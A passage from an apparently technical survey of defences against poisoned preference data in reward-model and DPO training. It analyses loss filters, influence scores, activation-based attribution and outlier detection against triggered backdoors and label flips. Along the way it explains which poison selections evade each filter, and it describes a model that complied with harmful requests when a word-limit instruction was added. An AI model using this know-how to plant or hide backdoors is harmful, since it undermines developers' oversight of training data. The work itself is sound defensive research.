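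Gains can also be small. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used co-teaching as a baseline on three datasets of rated answers with artificial label errors. Co-teaching lowered the reward model's squared error by 3% to 8%. Their own method, which drops labels that disagree with those of similar answers, lowered it by 11% to 36%. They concede that their method could fail if an adversary's labels imitate the patterns in clean data.

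All of these experiments involve far more bad labels than a poisoning attack would. The best text filter in the table caught 83% of the flips and wrongly flagged about 11% of the other comparisons. At the same rates, a developer with 212 poisons among 42,537 comparisons would catch 176 of them and flag about 4,800 clean comparisons, a precision of under 4%. Wrong labels should be easier to separate from right ones when there are fewer of them, because the ideal model then gives the right labels a higher probability. But thousands of honest mistakes could still rank as high on the list as the 212 poisons.

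### What a trigger changes

So far, the wrong labels have been scattered at random, so the model could reduce their loss only by memorising each one. When poisoned comparisons share a trigger, the model can instead reduce their loss by learning to associate the trigger with the wrong label.

Consider a reward model with only two features. The first is how much more harmful the chosen response is than the rejected one. The second is the same quantity when the prompt contains the trigger, and zero when it doesn't. The margin is a weighted sum of the two. Honest data teach the model a negative weight on the first feature, say −2, because people usually choose the less harmful response. The poison teaches it a positive weight on the second. Here is how the loss of three comparisons changes as the second weight grows from 0 to 5:

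| Comparison | Features | Weight 0 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, no trigger | (−1, 0) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Honest mistake, no trigger | (+1, 0) | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Poison with trigger | (+1, +1) | 2.13 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Before the model has learned the trigger, a poisoned comparison has the same loss as an honest mistake. Its loss falls to that of a correct label when the second weight reaches 4. At a weight of 5, its margin is −2 + 5 = 3, and its loss is lower than that of the honest data.

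The model's loss on the poison can fall further. Every triggered comparison in this example favours the harmful response, so training can keep raising the second weight. Wrong labels limit the size of the first weight by keeping the model from becoming too confident on untriggered comparisons. A weight of −2 is about what a model would learn if 12% of those comparisons were labelled wrongly, close to the 13% that Min and colleagues found in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

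This fits the theorem by Gui and colleagues, which requires fewer than half of the labels to be wrong, because all the labels of triggered comparisons are wrong. In their image experiments, when they moved half or more of a class's labels to another class, the wrong labels sometimes had a lower loss than the right ones.

A loss filter can even do harm here. Suppose the trigger is an ordinary sentence, such as "What do you think?", which Fu and colleagues used, and a few honest prompts also contain it. An honest comparison with such a prompt has features (−1, −1). Its margin is 2 − 5 = −3 and its loss is 3.05, higher than that of any comparison in the table. The filter would delete this honest comparison, which contradicts the backdoor, and keep the poisoned ones.

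The fewer poisoned comparisons there are, the longer their loss stays high. In the example, only triggered comparisons can move the second weight. If both weights start at zero and 0.5% of the data is poisoned, plain gradient descent at first moves the second weight about 150 times as slowly as the first. With 5% poisoned, it moves about 13 times as slowly. In practice the delay is probably much shorter, because the usual training algorithms take larger steps on weights that receive small gradients.

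In image classifiers, there may be no delay. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that the loss on images with a trigger falls significantly faster than the loss on clean images, so its defence looks for poison among the examples with the lowest loss. Early in training, it holds the loss of each example near a threshold, but the loss on backdoored images still falls below it. The developer isolates a small set of these images and later trains the model to unlearn them. A patch of pixels that always appears with the same class is much easier to learn than any other pattern in an image dataset. In preference data, however, the trigger alone doesn't indicate which response was chosen, so the model has to learn to reverse its judgment of harm when the trigger is present.

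### Testing the filter on a real backdoor

The most direct test comes from Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*. They carried out Rando and Tramèr's attack on the same 42,537 harmlessness comparisons, but trained the language models with DPO. They chose which comparisons to poison in four ways:

- at random;
- by DPO score, which means training a model on the clean data first and taking the comparisons with the largest margins, where that model is surest that the label is right;
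- by gradient projection, which means taking the comparisons whose gradients point most strongly in the average direction for the dataset;
- by DPO score and topic, which means sorting the highest-scoring comparisons into groups with similar prompts and drawing evenly from each group.

Using DPO score to choose which comparisons to poison made the attack far more efficient. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. After five epochs, a Llama 2 model with 0.5% of its data poisoned this way averaged 3.42. Random poisoning averaged only 2.26 at 0.5% and needed 4% of the data to reach 3.43. Gradient projection fell between the two methods, and spreading the poison across topics did no better than using DPO score alone.

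Pathmanathan and colleagues then took a Mistral model trained with 5% poison (about 2,100 comparisons) and removed the 10% of the data with the highest loss. They tested this filter on poisons chosen at random, by DPO score and by gradient projection, and it missed most of the poisons of all three kinds. Removing the comparisons with the lowest loss instead caught about 60% of the poisons chosen by DPO score but did not work well on the other two kinds.

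The two-feature example suggests why. DPO score picks comparisons in which one response is much more harmful than the other. If the difference is 2 instead of 1, the poison has features (+2, +2), a margin of 6 and a loss of 0.002, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking. A random poison usually involves a smaller difference. At 0.3, its margin is 0.9 and its loss is 0.34, the same as for an honest comparison with a difference of 0.45. It would be somewhere in the middle of the ranking, which neither filter covers. This mechanism is only a guess, but it accounts for every result except the gradient-projection one.

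The low-loss filter caught 60% of the poison, but it also discards honest comparisons. If it also removed 10% of the data, about 30% of what it removed was poison. That share would fall to about 4% if 0.5% of the data were poisoned and the detection and false-positive rates stayed the same. The discarded honest comparisons would also be the ones the model had learned best. The filter may still be useful as a deterrent, because an attacker who wants to avoid it has to give up the most efficient poisons and might need about eight times as many random ones.

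Pathmanathan and colleagues tried two other defences from image classification. One of them, the spectral method, takes the model's last-layer representation of each example, finds the direction in which these representations vary most, and removes the examples farthest along it. In an image classifier, the trigger decides the predicted class, so it tends to dominate the last layers and the poisons end up together at one extreme. The longer version of the paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025), describes a test on a Mistral model that applied the method to each of the last two layers and checked how much of the poison was in the top 10%. Neither layer showed any separation between poisoned and clean examples, although the model had clearly learned the backdoor. This may be because a language model's last layers have to predict the next word, and a trigger somewhere in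 the prompt need not dominate them.

The other defence groups comparisons by their gradients in the last layer and drops the small, isolated groups. Pathmanathan and colleagues sorted the gradients of a Llama model into 5 and then 10 clusters after the second, third and fourth epochs. The only clusters that consisted mainly of poison held between one and five comparisons each, too few for their removal to matter. The original defence relies on poisoned data separating from clean data early in training, so the first check, after the second epoch, may have been too late.

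The spectral and gradient methods that failed at 5% poison would probably also fail at 0.5%, since a smaller group of poisons should be harder to see. Loss also failed at 5%, but it may still work at 0.5%, because a model learns a trigger later when less of the data contains it. The 212 random poisons that barely changed the Llama model's answers after five epochs may well still have had a high loss, but that would mean a high-loss filter works best on attacks that have not yet succeeded.

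Rando and Tramèr's reward models trained with 0.5% poison scored the harmful response higher in only slightly more than half of new comparisons containing the trigger. If the training poisons behaved similarly, their losses would mostly be around 0.69, the loss when both responses get the same score. That is well below the loss of a clear-cut honest mistake and well above that of a well-learned correct label. A filter that removes the comparisons with the highest or lowest losses could therefore miss the poisons, even though the reward model is already corrupt.

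### Which poisons, and when

Putting theory and experiments together, the loss of a poisoned comparison should develop roughly like this:

| Poison | Early in the first epoch | After several epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered flips of clear-cut comparisons | High | Lower, as the model memorises them |
| Flips of close calls | Barely raised | Barely raised or low |
| Flips tied to a trigger | High until the model learns the trigger | Ordinary or low |
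| Clean-label poison | Ordinary or low | Ordinary or low |

Scattered flips are the easiest to find but the least useful to an attacker. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model harmful without a trigger, by flipping labels alone. To get the same effect, they had to flip about 25% of the data when they chose it by DPO score and 50% when they chose it at random, and few attackers control that much of a dataset.

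The second row describes the attack in which Wang, Wu and colleagues made answers longer by flipping comparisons with small margins. At a margin of 0.1, a flip raises the loss only from 0.64 to 0.74, so a loss filter has almost nothing to detect.

A model can learn a trigger quickly, so the high loss can disappear well before the planted behaviour becomes reliable. In a small DPO test, Wu and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data with comparisons about AI in which the chosen response was hostile to it. Before training, two models gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 6.5% and 1.3% of the poisoned comparisons. After one epoch, they did so in 98.7% and 99.6%. Wherever training reversed the order, the DPO margin must be positive, so at least 92% and 98% of the poisoned comparisons had a loss below 0.69. Yet the models gave hostile answers to only 30% and 7% of new prompts about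 AI.

There is no reason to expect clean-label poison to have a high loss at any stage. When Duan and colleagues showed people 120 pairs of images from their attack, the majority picked the image the attacker wanted them to choose in 92% of the pairs. A reward model that has learned ordinary human taste would also score that image higher in most pairs.

The best time to measure the loss is after the model has learned to tell good answers from bad in general, but before it has learned the trigger or memorised individual labels. Under DPO, the start of training is too early, because every comparison starts with the same loss, 0.69. The loss of a triggered flip should rise from there as the model learns from honest data, then fall as it learns the trigger. None of these experiments tracked that rise and fall within the first epoch, so how long the loss stays high in a language model is unknown.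 Recording each comparison's loss in the first epoch, just before the model trains on it, is a precaution that takes little extra compute. The model cannot have memorised that label yet, although it may have learned the trigger from other poisoned comparisons.

More epochs make loss less informative for both random and triggered flips. In the Llama model with 0.5% of its data poisoned, selected by DPO score, the harmfulness rating rose from 2.09 after two epochs to 2.61, 2.96 and 3.42 after three, four and five. Averaging the loss over epochs, as Gui and colleagues recommend, smooths out fluctuations when the errors are random. For triggered flips, it would combine the few early losses that might reveal them with later losses too low to do so. A model that never trained on the poison would avoid this problem because it could not learn the trigger.

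## Can influence scores find the comparisons that cause a behaviour?

An influence score estimates how training on a label changed the model, usually its loss on a small validation set that the developer trusts, whereas loss measures how badly the model fits the label. Statisticians developed the idea of influence in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. On preference data, influence scores have found biased labels much better than loss has. But they depend heavily on the validation set, and a set without a backdoor's trigger contains almost no information about that backdoor.

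### The influence of one comparison

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $\ell_i$ the preference loss on comparison $i$, and $n$ the number of training comparisons. Ordinary training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss. Now give comparison $i$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_j(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_i(\theta)$$

At the new minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

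$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_i = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. By the chain rule, the validation loss $L_{\text{val}}$ changes at the rate

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

The training gradient $\nabla \ell_i$ is how the comparison pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts this push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions that the rest of the data barely constrains. The validation gradient determines whether the change raises or lowers the validation loss.

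A positive score means that more weight on the comparison would raise the validation loss, so high scores are suspicious. Deleting the comparison amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, which changes the validation loss by about $-I_i/n$. Min and colleagues use the same sign convention, although they call comparisons with positive scores "negatively-contributing".

The preference loss has a simple gradient, $-\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i$, where $m_i$ is the margin. For a single validation comparison with margin $m_v$, the score is therefore

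$$I_i = -\,\sigma(-m_v)\;\sigma(-m_i)\;\nabla m_v^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla m_i$$

Koh and Liang give the same formula for logistic regression. The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the weight that DPO gives a comparison, and it equals $1 - e^{-\ell_i}$. A comparison that the model has fitted well therefore has little influence, unless the inverse Hessian offsets the small weight. This is a problem for detecting triggered poison, because the model often fits it very well.

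Koh and Liang tested the formula by removing single images from the training set of a handwritten-digit classifier and retraining it. The test loss changed by close to the predicted amount. Their classifier was a logistic regression, whose training loss has a single minimum. A large network's training loss has no unique minimum, and training usually stops before reaching one, so influence scores estimate the effect of removing an example less accurately.

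### Making it affordable

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 quintillion entries. Researchers shrink the problem in several steps.

Min and colleagues trained a reward model from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Only 42 million parameters changed in training, so only those need gradients, but their Hessian would still have 1.8 quadrillion entries.

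Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid building that matrix at all. They first replace the second derivatives with products of gradients, $g_j g_j^{\top}$, where $g_j$ is the gradient on example $j$. The two agree on average if the labels are as random as the model's probabilities imply. They treat each layer separately, and add a small constant $\lambda$ along the diagonal, which is called damping. Without damping the matrix would have no inverse, because a layer usually has more weights than there are training examples. Then comes the step specific to DataInf, which swaps averaging and inversion:

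$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j g_j^{\top} + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \big(g_j g_j^{\top} + \lambda I\big)^{-1} = \frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_j \Big(I - \frac{g_j g_j^{\top}}{\lambda + g_j^{\top} g_j}\Big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The right-hand side has no matrix inversion, and the score needs only dot products between gradients. But replacing the inverse of an average with the average of the inverses introduces an error. For the numbers 1 and 9, the first is 0.2 and the second is about 0.56. Kwon and colleagues proved a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of weights in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA.

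Kwon and colleagues compared DataInf with exact influence scores on a small language model, after flipping 20% of the labels in some text classification tasks. On one task, DataInf's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the exact ones, compared with 0.50 for a method that left out the Hessian. On another, computing 4,500 scores took 13 seconds with DataInf and more than three hours with the exact method. DataInf found the flipped labels about as well as the exact scores did, and sometimes better. They suggest this is partly because correctly labelled but ambiguous examples can also have a large influence.

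DataInf needs dot products between many pairs of gradients, and each gradient in Min and colleagues' reward model takes up 160 megabytes. Their contribution was to compress the gradients by random projection. They shuffle each gradient's 42 million entries, flip the sign of each entry at random, divide them into 65,536 equal bins and add up each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. This approximately preserves the dot products, because the unwanted products between different entries have random signs and tend to cancel.

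| | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one gradient | 160 MB | 256 KB |
| Storage for 100,000 comparisons | 15.6 TB | 24.4 GB |
| Time to score 100,000 comparisons | 28.8 hours | 11.1 hours, plus 92 seconds |
| AUROC for length bias | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| AUROC for sycophancy bias | 0.715 | 0.711 |

DataInf is slower because it computes every gradient at least twice instead of storing 15.6 terabytes. With compression, computing and compressing the gradients takes 11.1 hours, and calculating the scores takes 92 seconds. A developer who has stored the compressed gradients can therefore try another validation set within minutes.

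### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of bias, each in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For length bias, they took a random fifth of the comparisons and flipped the label wherever the shorter response had been chosen, which changed 6.56% of all labels. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate each response from 1 to 5. They flipped the label if the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points, which affected 4.17% of the data.

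They then built a validation set to oppose each bias. The one for length held 2,629 comparisons in which annotators had preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy held 171 in which they had preferred the less sycophantic response. These are the AUROCs for influence and four alternatives:

| Score | Length bias | Sycophancy bias |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Low confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
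| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the validation set | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance to nearest validation examples | 0.582 | 0.533 |

The confidence score ranks comparisons by the probability the reward model assigns to the label, so it ranks them in the same order as training loss. Its weak result is consistent with loss falling on flipped labels that share a pattern. The influence score did better because its validation set came from people who preferred the opposite.

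An AUROC of 0.711 is still low for practical use. To catch 80% of the sycophancy flips, the detector had to flag 51% of the other comparisons. Only about 6% of the flagged comparisons would then be flips, compared with 4% of comparisons picked at random.

Min and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples each and had them pick the more helpful response in each pair. At the same false-positive rates as these judges, influence scores caught more flips, by 5.3% and 25.6% for length and by 14.8% and 11.9% for sycophancy. Giving Gemini up to 50 examples did not help. Both models date from 2024, and a current one might well close the smallest of these gaps.

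The most convincing test used the original labels, with no flips added. Four people, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 comparisons with the highest influence scores and 100 random ones, without knowing which response the original annotators had chosen.

| Comparisons | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length: 100 highest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Length: 100 at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |
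| Sycophancy: 100 highest scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy: 100 at random | 33 | 59 | 8 |

So influence scores find real labelling errors. For length bias, the highest-ranked comparisons had over three times as many errors as a random sample. The gain was smaller for sycophancy because the random sample already had many errors. It came from a different part of the helpfulness data, where a third of the labels looked wrong.

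For someone looking for poison, though, those 47 and 55 wrong labels would be false alarms. The experiments with flips also don't show how well the method would work against an attacker, because the flips simulate a biased labeller. They most resemble the attack on answer length by Wang, Wu and colleagues, but that attack chose its flips carefully, while Min and colleagues flipped every comparison their rule covered. A backdoor differs more fundamentally, because its flips conflict with honest data only when the trigger is present.

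### What the validation set contributes

A validation set can be small, and its content matters far more than its size. Accuracy stopped improving at about 50 comparisons for length bias and 100 for sycophancy, few enough for an expert to label in a day.

When Min and colleagues used validation comparisons in which the annotators had preferred the longer response, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.800 to 0.202, almost exactly what reversing the ranking would give. Both validation sets came from honest annotators, and in both the chosen response was supposed to be the more helpful one. The score evidently measured mostly whether a comparison pushed the model towards longer or shorter answers, and the validation set determined which direction counted as harm. A developer who picked the wrong set would delete honest labels and keep flipped ones.

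A simple alternative is to flag every comparison in which the chosen response is the longer one. This would catch every flipped comparison, since the chosen response is longer in all of them, but it would also flag roughly two thirds of the rest, giving an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.69. Influence scores do better than that, so they detect something besides length. But the length rule takes almost no computation, and it beats the confidence and distance scores.

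The validation data also has to resemble the training data. The AUROC dropped to 0.62 when the validation set was 145 comparisons from HelpSteer2, again chosen so that the shorter response was the better one. HelpSteer2's prompts come from real conversations with ChatGPT and range from single keywords to long instructions, while Anthropic's are mostly plain questions. HelpSteer2's responses also came from a newer model. A developer who has to use trusted data from elsewhere will probably lose most of the method's advantage over loss.

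Min and colleagues also used influence scores to describe how a labeller chooses. They simulated an expert and a novice who rated answers on the same four qualities but weighted them differently. The expert labelled 432 comparisons and the novice 8,218. They used the influence of the novice's labels on the expert's validation set to estimate how the novice should change the weights. The novice's agreement with the expert started at about 73% and rose by 15.8% with these changes, while changes based on the two distance measures lowered it. A developer could use the same approach to work out what a suspect annotator had been rewarding.

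### Influence and a trigger

The two-feature reward model from the discussion of loss illustrates the backdoor case. Its final weights are −2 and 5, so an honest mistake without the trigger, with features (+1, 0), has a margin of −2, and a poisoned comparison, with features (+1, +1), has a margin of 3. If the validation set contains only correctly labelled comparisons without the trigger, each has features (−1, 0) and a margin of 2.

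If we replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, the influence score is minus the dot product of the two gradients. This gives 0.119 × 0.881 = 0.105 for the honest mistake and 0.119 × 0.047 = 0.0057 for the poison. The honest mistake scores about 19 times as high, entirely because the model has fitted the poison and not the mistake.

Using the actual inverse Hessian makes this worse. Suppose 0.5% of the training data is poisoned and the rest has no trigger. The untriggered comparisons determine the first weight, so counting a poisoned comparison more heavily in training changes only the second weight. The validation loss stays the same, and the poisoned comparison's influence is exactly zero. That score is correct, because the poison does no harm on ordinary prompts.

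The second validation set has the trigger in its prompts and correct labels, so its features are (−1, −1). The table gives the scores for both validation sets under four treatments of the Hessian. Scores are comparable only within the same row and validation set.

| Treatment of the Hessian | No trigger: mistake | No trigger: poison | Trigger: mistake | Trigger: poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.105 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
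| DataInf | 4.8 | 0.26 | 38 | 11 |
| Exact, with damping | 0.96 | 0.05 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Exact, no damping | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

When the validation set contains the trigger and the inverse Hessian is exact, influence scores perfectly separate the poisoned comparisons from the clean ones. Only 0.5% of the data constrains the second weight, so even a small gradient can change it a lot. Koh and Liang describe the general effect that a gradient has more influence if it points in a direction in which the training data varies little.

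The approximations remove most of that advantage. The damped rows use the same damping strength as Kwon and colleagues, a tenth of the average squared gradient per weight, which is about 0.005 here. The poisoned data contributes a curvature of only 0.0002 in the trigger's direction, much less than the damping, so the poison scores only slightly higher than the honest mistake. Under DataInf it scores less than a third as high as the mistake. We can infer little about the exact numbers for a model with 42 million weights from one with two, but rare triggers will always produce directions with little curvature, which damping distorts most.

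Experiments on the value of the Hessian point the same way, but the evidence from preference data is weak. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared influence scores computed with an iterative approximation to the inverse Hessian with scores that used the identity matrix instead. The identity version was about as good as random choice at picking harmful comparisons to remove, and the Hessian version did slightly better. They suggest that harmful examples lie where the loss curves steeply. However, the two methods largely agreed on which comparisons were worst, and the difference in accuracy on 1,000 test comparisons could be due to chance. Kwon and colleagues found a clearer difference on a related task, using a language model that had learned ten types of maths problem. They used influence scores to find the training problems of the same type as a test problem. DataInf reached an AUROC of 1.00, compared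 with 0.77 without the Hessian.

A high-loss filter would delete honest comparisons whose prompts happen to contain the trigger. Influence scores avoid this mistake because these comparisons train the model to do the opposite of the backdoor, so their influence is zero or negative in every version of the example.

However, a developer who knows the trigger word can search the prompts for it. A triggered validation set would be more useful when the trigger is a topic, a style, or an ordinary sentence that also appears in many clean prompts.

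Even exact scores treat each comparison separately. In the example, removing one of the 212 poisoned comparisons has little effect because the other 211 train the same behaviour. Adding up the exact scores for all 212 gives a predicted drop of about 1.0 in the loss on triggered validation comparisons if they are all removed, but the true drop is 2.9 if the second weight stays at zero without them.

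Comparisons can also depend on each other in the opposite way. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found poisoned examples that failed to plant a backdoor by themselves but did so reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples helped the model learn which feature was the trigger. An influence score computed on a model trained only on the poisoned examples could therefore miss them, and scores might attribute part of the backdoor to clean examples.

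### Attribution from activations

Another way to trace a behaviour back to comparisons is to look at activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads text. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, applied this to OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after DPO. Nobody had poisoned its data, but DPO had given it a behaviour much like a backdoor. The earlier version refused harmful requests even when they ended in an instruction about format, such as "(no more than 50 words)". The later version often complied with those requests, though it still refused when the instruction was absent. On one request for false information about a competitor, the later version complied in 95 of 100 attempts with the word limit and in none of 100 without it.

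Their method has three steps.

1. Take prompts on which the two versions behave differently. Feed both answers to the earlier version, average the activations in one layer over each answer, and subtract the earlier model's answer from the later one's. The mean of these differences over all the prompts is the behaviour vector, $b$.
2. For each training comparison, compute the same kind of difference between the chosen response and the rejected one, $d_j$.
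3. Rank the comparisons by the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_j$.

In symbols, if $a(x,y)$ is the average activation over response $y$ to prompt $x$,

$$b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad d_j = a(x_j, y_j^{\text{chosen}}) - a(x_j, y_j^{\text{rejected}})$$

A comparison ranks high if its label rewards the same change that training produced. Swapping the label reverses the sign of its score.

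*Concept Influence* (2026) shows that simple methods like this one are first-order approximations to an influence function that measures how training data affects a concept inside the model. They performed about as well as the full calculation and ran more than ten times as fast.

This score has an advantage for triggered poison because all the activations come from the model before DPO, so it has no factor that shrinks when the model fits a label. If we treat the two features in the earlier example as activations, the behaviour vector is (+1, +1), the poison has a cosine similarity of 1, and an honest mistake without the trigger has 0.71, so the poison now ranks first. Real activations may not represent the trigger this clearly. In the case Xiao and Aranguri studied, adding their behaviour vector to the earlier model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when the formatting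 instruction that set off the behaviour was present.

To build the vector, they had a language model write 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 that only the later model complied with, and only when the prompt included the formatting instruction. They ranked all 378,000 comparisons in OLMo 2's DPO data, removed the highest-ranked ones, and retrained the model. On 120 prompts from a public collection of conversations, removing the top 30,000 comparisons cut the rate of harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those comparisons instead cut it by 78%, but slightly worsened results on a maths test.

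The larger effect from switching suggests that many of the original labels were wrong. In the five highest-ranked comparisons, the chosen response complied with a crude or sexual request and the rejected one refused. But one of these requests was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and many honest annotators would prefer the poem to a refusal. Removal and switching both made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

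Twenty models had written the responses in this dataset. Removing every comparison that involved any of the four worst models cut the behaviour by 84%, the best result. If all 20 had contributed equally, though, this would have discarded more than a third of the data, far more than 30,000 comparisons. The result is still encouraging for developers who record each response's source, because a source is easier to identify than thousands of separate comparisons. In an attack, the equivalent source would be an annotator or a contributor.

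Xiao and Aranguri compared their activation-based ranking with two others. One used GPT-5-mini to rate each response's toxicity and ranked comparisons by the difference. The other adapted LESS, an approximate influence method that compares compressed gradients without an inverse Hessian. They built its validation set from the same 150 prompts and marked the harmful answer as chosen, so here the suspicious comparisons were the ones that would lower the validation loss. With 30,000 comparisons removed, the activation method reduced the behaviour most. At the smallest number removed, the other two reduced it more, which matters when poison is rare and a developer wants the highest-ranked comparisons to be the poisoned ones.

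Once the vector exists, scoring the whole dataset takes about 12 hours on one H100 processor and costs $30. The gradient method takes 128 hours and costs $320, and the language-model judge costs $500. These figures leave out finding the 150 prompts, which the vector and gradient methods need but the judge doesn't. To find them, Xiao and Aranguri sampled 100 answers to each of the 8,000 prompts from each of two models, both with and without a formatting instruction, which makes 3.2 million answers to generate and grade.

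We cannot compute a detection rate from this experiment, because nobody knows which comparisons caused the behaviour. The method also does not work for every behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed up to 60,000 comparisons without reducing sycophancy. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) describes similar failures with supervised fine-tuning data. For most behaviours of an OLMo model, removing data selected using activations, gradients or a language-model judge worked no better than removing data at random. Removing 10% of the documents did not make the model say "Your feelings are valid" less often, although fewer than 0.2% of documents contained the relevant words. The methods worked when the researchers mixed a distinct set of harmful examples into benign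 data. The judge did best, followed by a probe that reads activations. Triggered poison is closer to that case, since an attacker also adds a distinct set of comparisons with a common purpose.

A developer has to notice a behaviour before tracing it. Xiao and Aranguri found theirs in real conversations, where the harmful requests followed an unusually regular format. They also tried to find behaviours automatically, by comparing random prompts with random training comparisons and grouping those that matched. One group showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests in general, but Xiao and Aranguri don't claim that this would have led them to the role of the formatting instruction. A secret trigger would be even harder to find this way, because random prompts don't contain it and the model's answers to them would show no sign of the backdoor.

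## Do poisoned comparisons stand out as statistical outliers?

Outlier statistics don't need a trusted validation set, as influence scores do, or a behaviour that someone has already noticed, as ranking by activations does. A developer represents each comparison as a vector and flags those in unusual positions. This can remove nearly all of the poison from image classifiers' training data. It has mostly failed on preference data, because attackers can achieve their goals with ordinary responses, and flipping a label barely changes the vector. The method works much better when an attacker puts the same words into many responses.

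### From a comparison to a point

The coordinates usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. A comparison has a prompt and two responses, so the developer has to decide what to embed:

- the prompt, which may contain a trigger but stays the same when an attacker flips the label;
- the chosen response, which a flip replaces with the other response;
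- the chosen response minus the rejected one, where a flip reverses the sign of every coordinate;
- both responses joined end to end, the chosen one first, where a flip swaps the two halves.

The attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* works with the difference, using embeddings from a small frozen language model.

The simplest outlier score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point $z$ lies from the mean $\mu$, relative to how much the data vary in that direction:

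$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and which ones vary together. Suppose we describe each comparison by two differences between the chosen and the rejected response, one in length and one in level of detail. We scale both to a standard deviation of 1. Longer responses tend to be more detailed, so let the correlation be 0.8. People slightly prefer longer and more detailed responses, so let both means be 0.2. Then

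$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

A comparison at (1.2, 1.2) has a chosen response that is both longer and more detailed. It differs from the mean by (1, 1), so $D^2 = (1 - 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 1.11$ and $D = 1.05$. A second comparison, at (1.2, −0.8), has a chosen response that is longer but less detailed. It differs from the mean by (1, −1), which is the same ordinary distance, but $D^2 = (1 + 1.6 + 1)/0.36 = 10$ and $D = 3.16$. If the data follow a bell curve, 1% of comparisons have $D$ above 3.03, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag the second comparison.

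If an attacker flips the first comparison, it moves to (−1.2, −1.2), and its distance rises only from 1.05 to 1.48. About a third of honest comparisons lie farther out, so the detector misses the flip, even though it flags an unusual honest comparison. In general, a flip changes $D^2$ by $4\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z$, which is zero when the mean $\mu$ is zero. A flip can therefore change the score only to the extent that chosen responses differ from rejected ones in the same way throughout the dataset.

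Other methods make different assumptions about where the poison lies:

| Method | Which points get a high score | Where the poison has to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Points far from the mean, relative to the spread | Outside a single oval cloud of honest data |
| Nearest neighbours | Points whose closest neighbours are far away | Alone, in sparse regions |
| Isolation forest | Points that a few random cuts separate from the rest | Alone, with extreme values |
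| Spectral signature | Points far along the direction in which the data vary most | Together, and far enough away to create that direction |
| Clustering | Points in a small or unusually tight group | Together, in a group of their own |

An isolation forest builds many trees, each of which splits the data at a random cut-off on a random coordinate and repeats this until every point is alone. It then averages the number of cuts each point needed across the trees. Clustering methods often use k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. The version in *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) compresses the embeddings to at most 50 dimensions, forms two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious.

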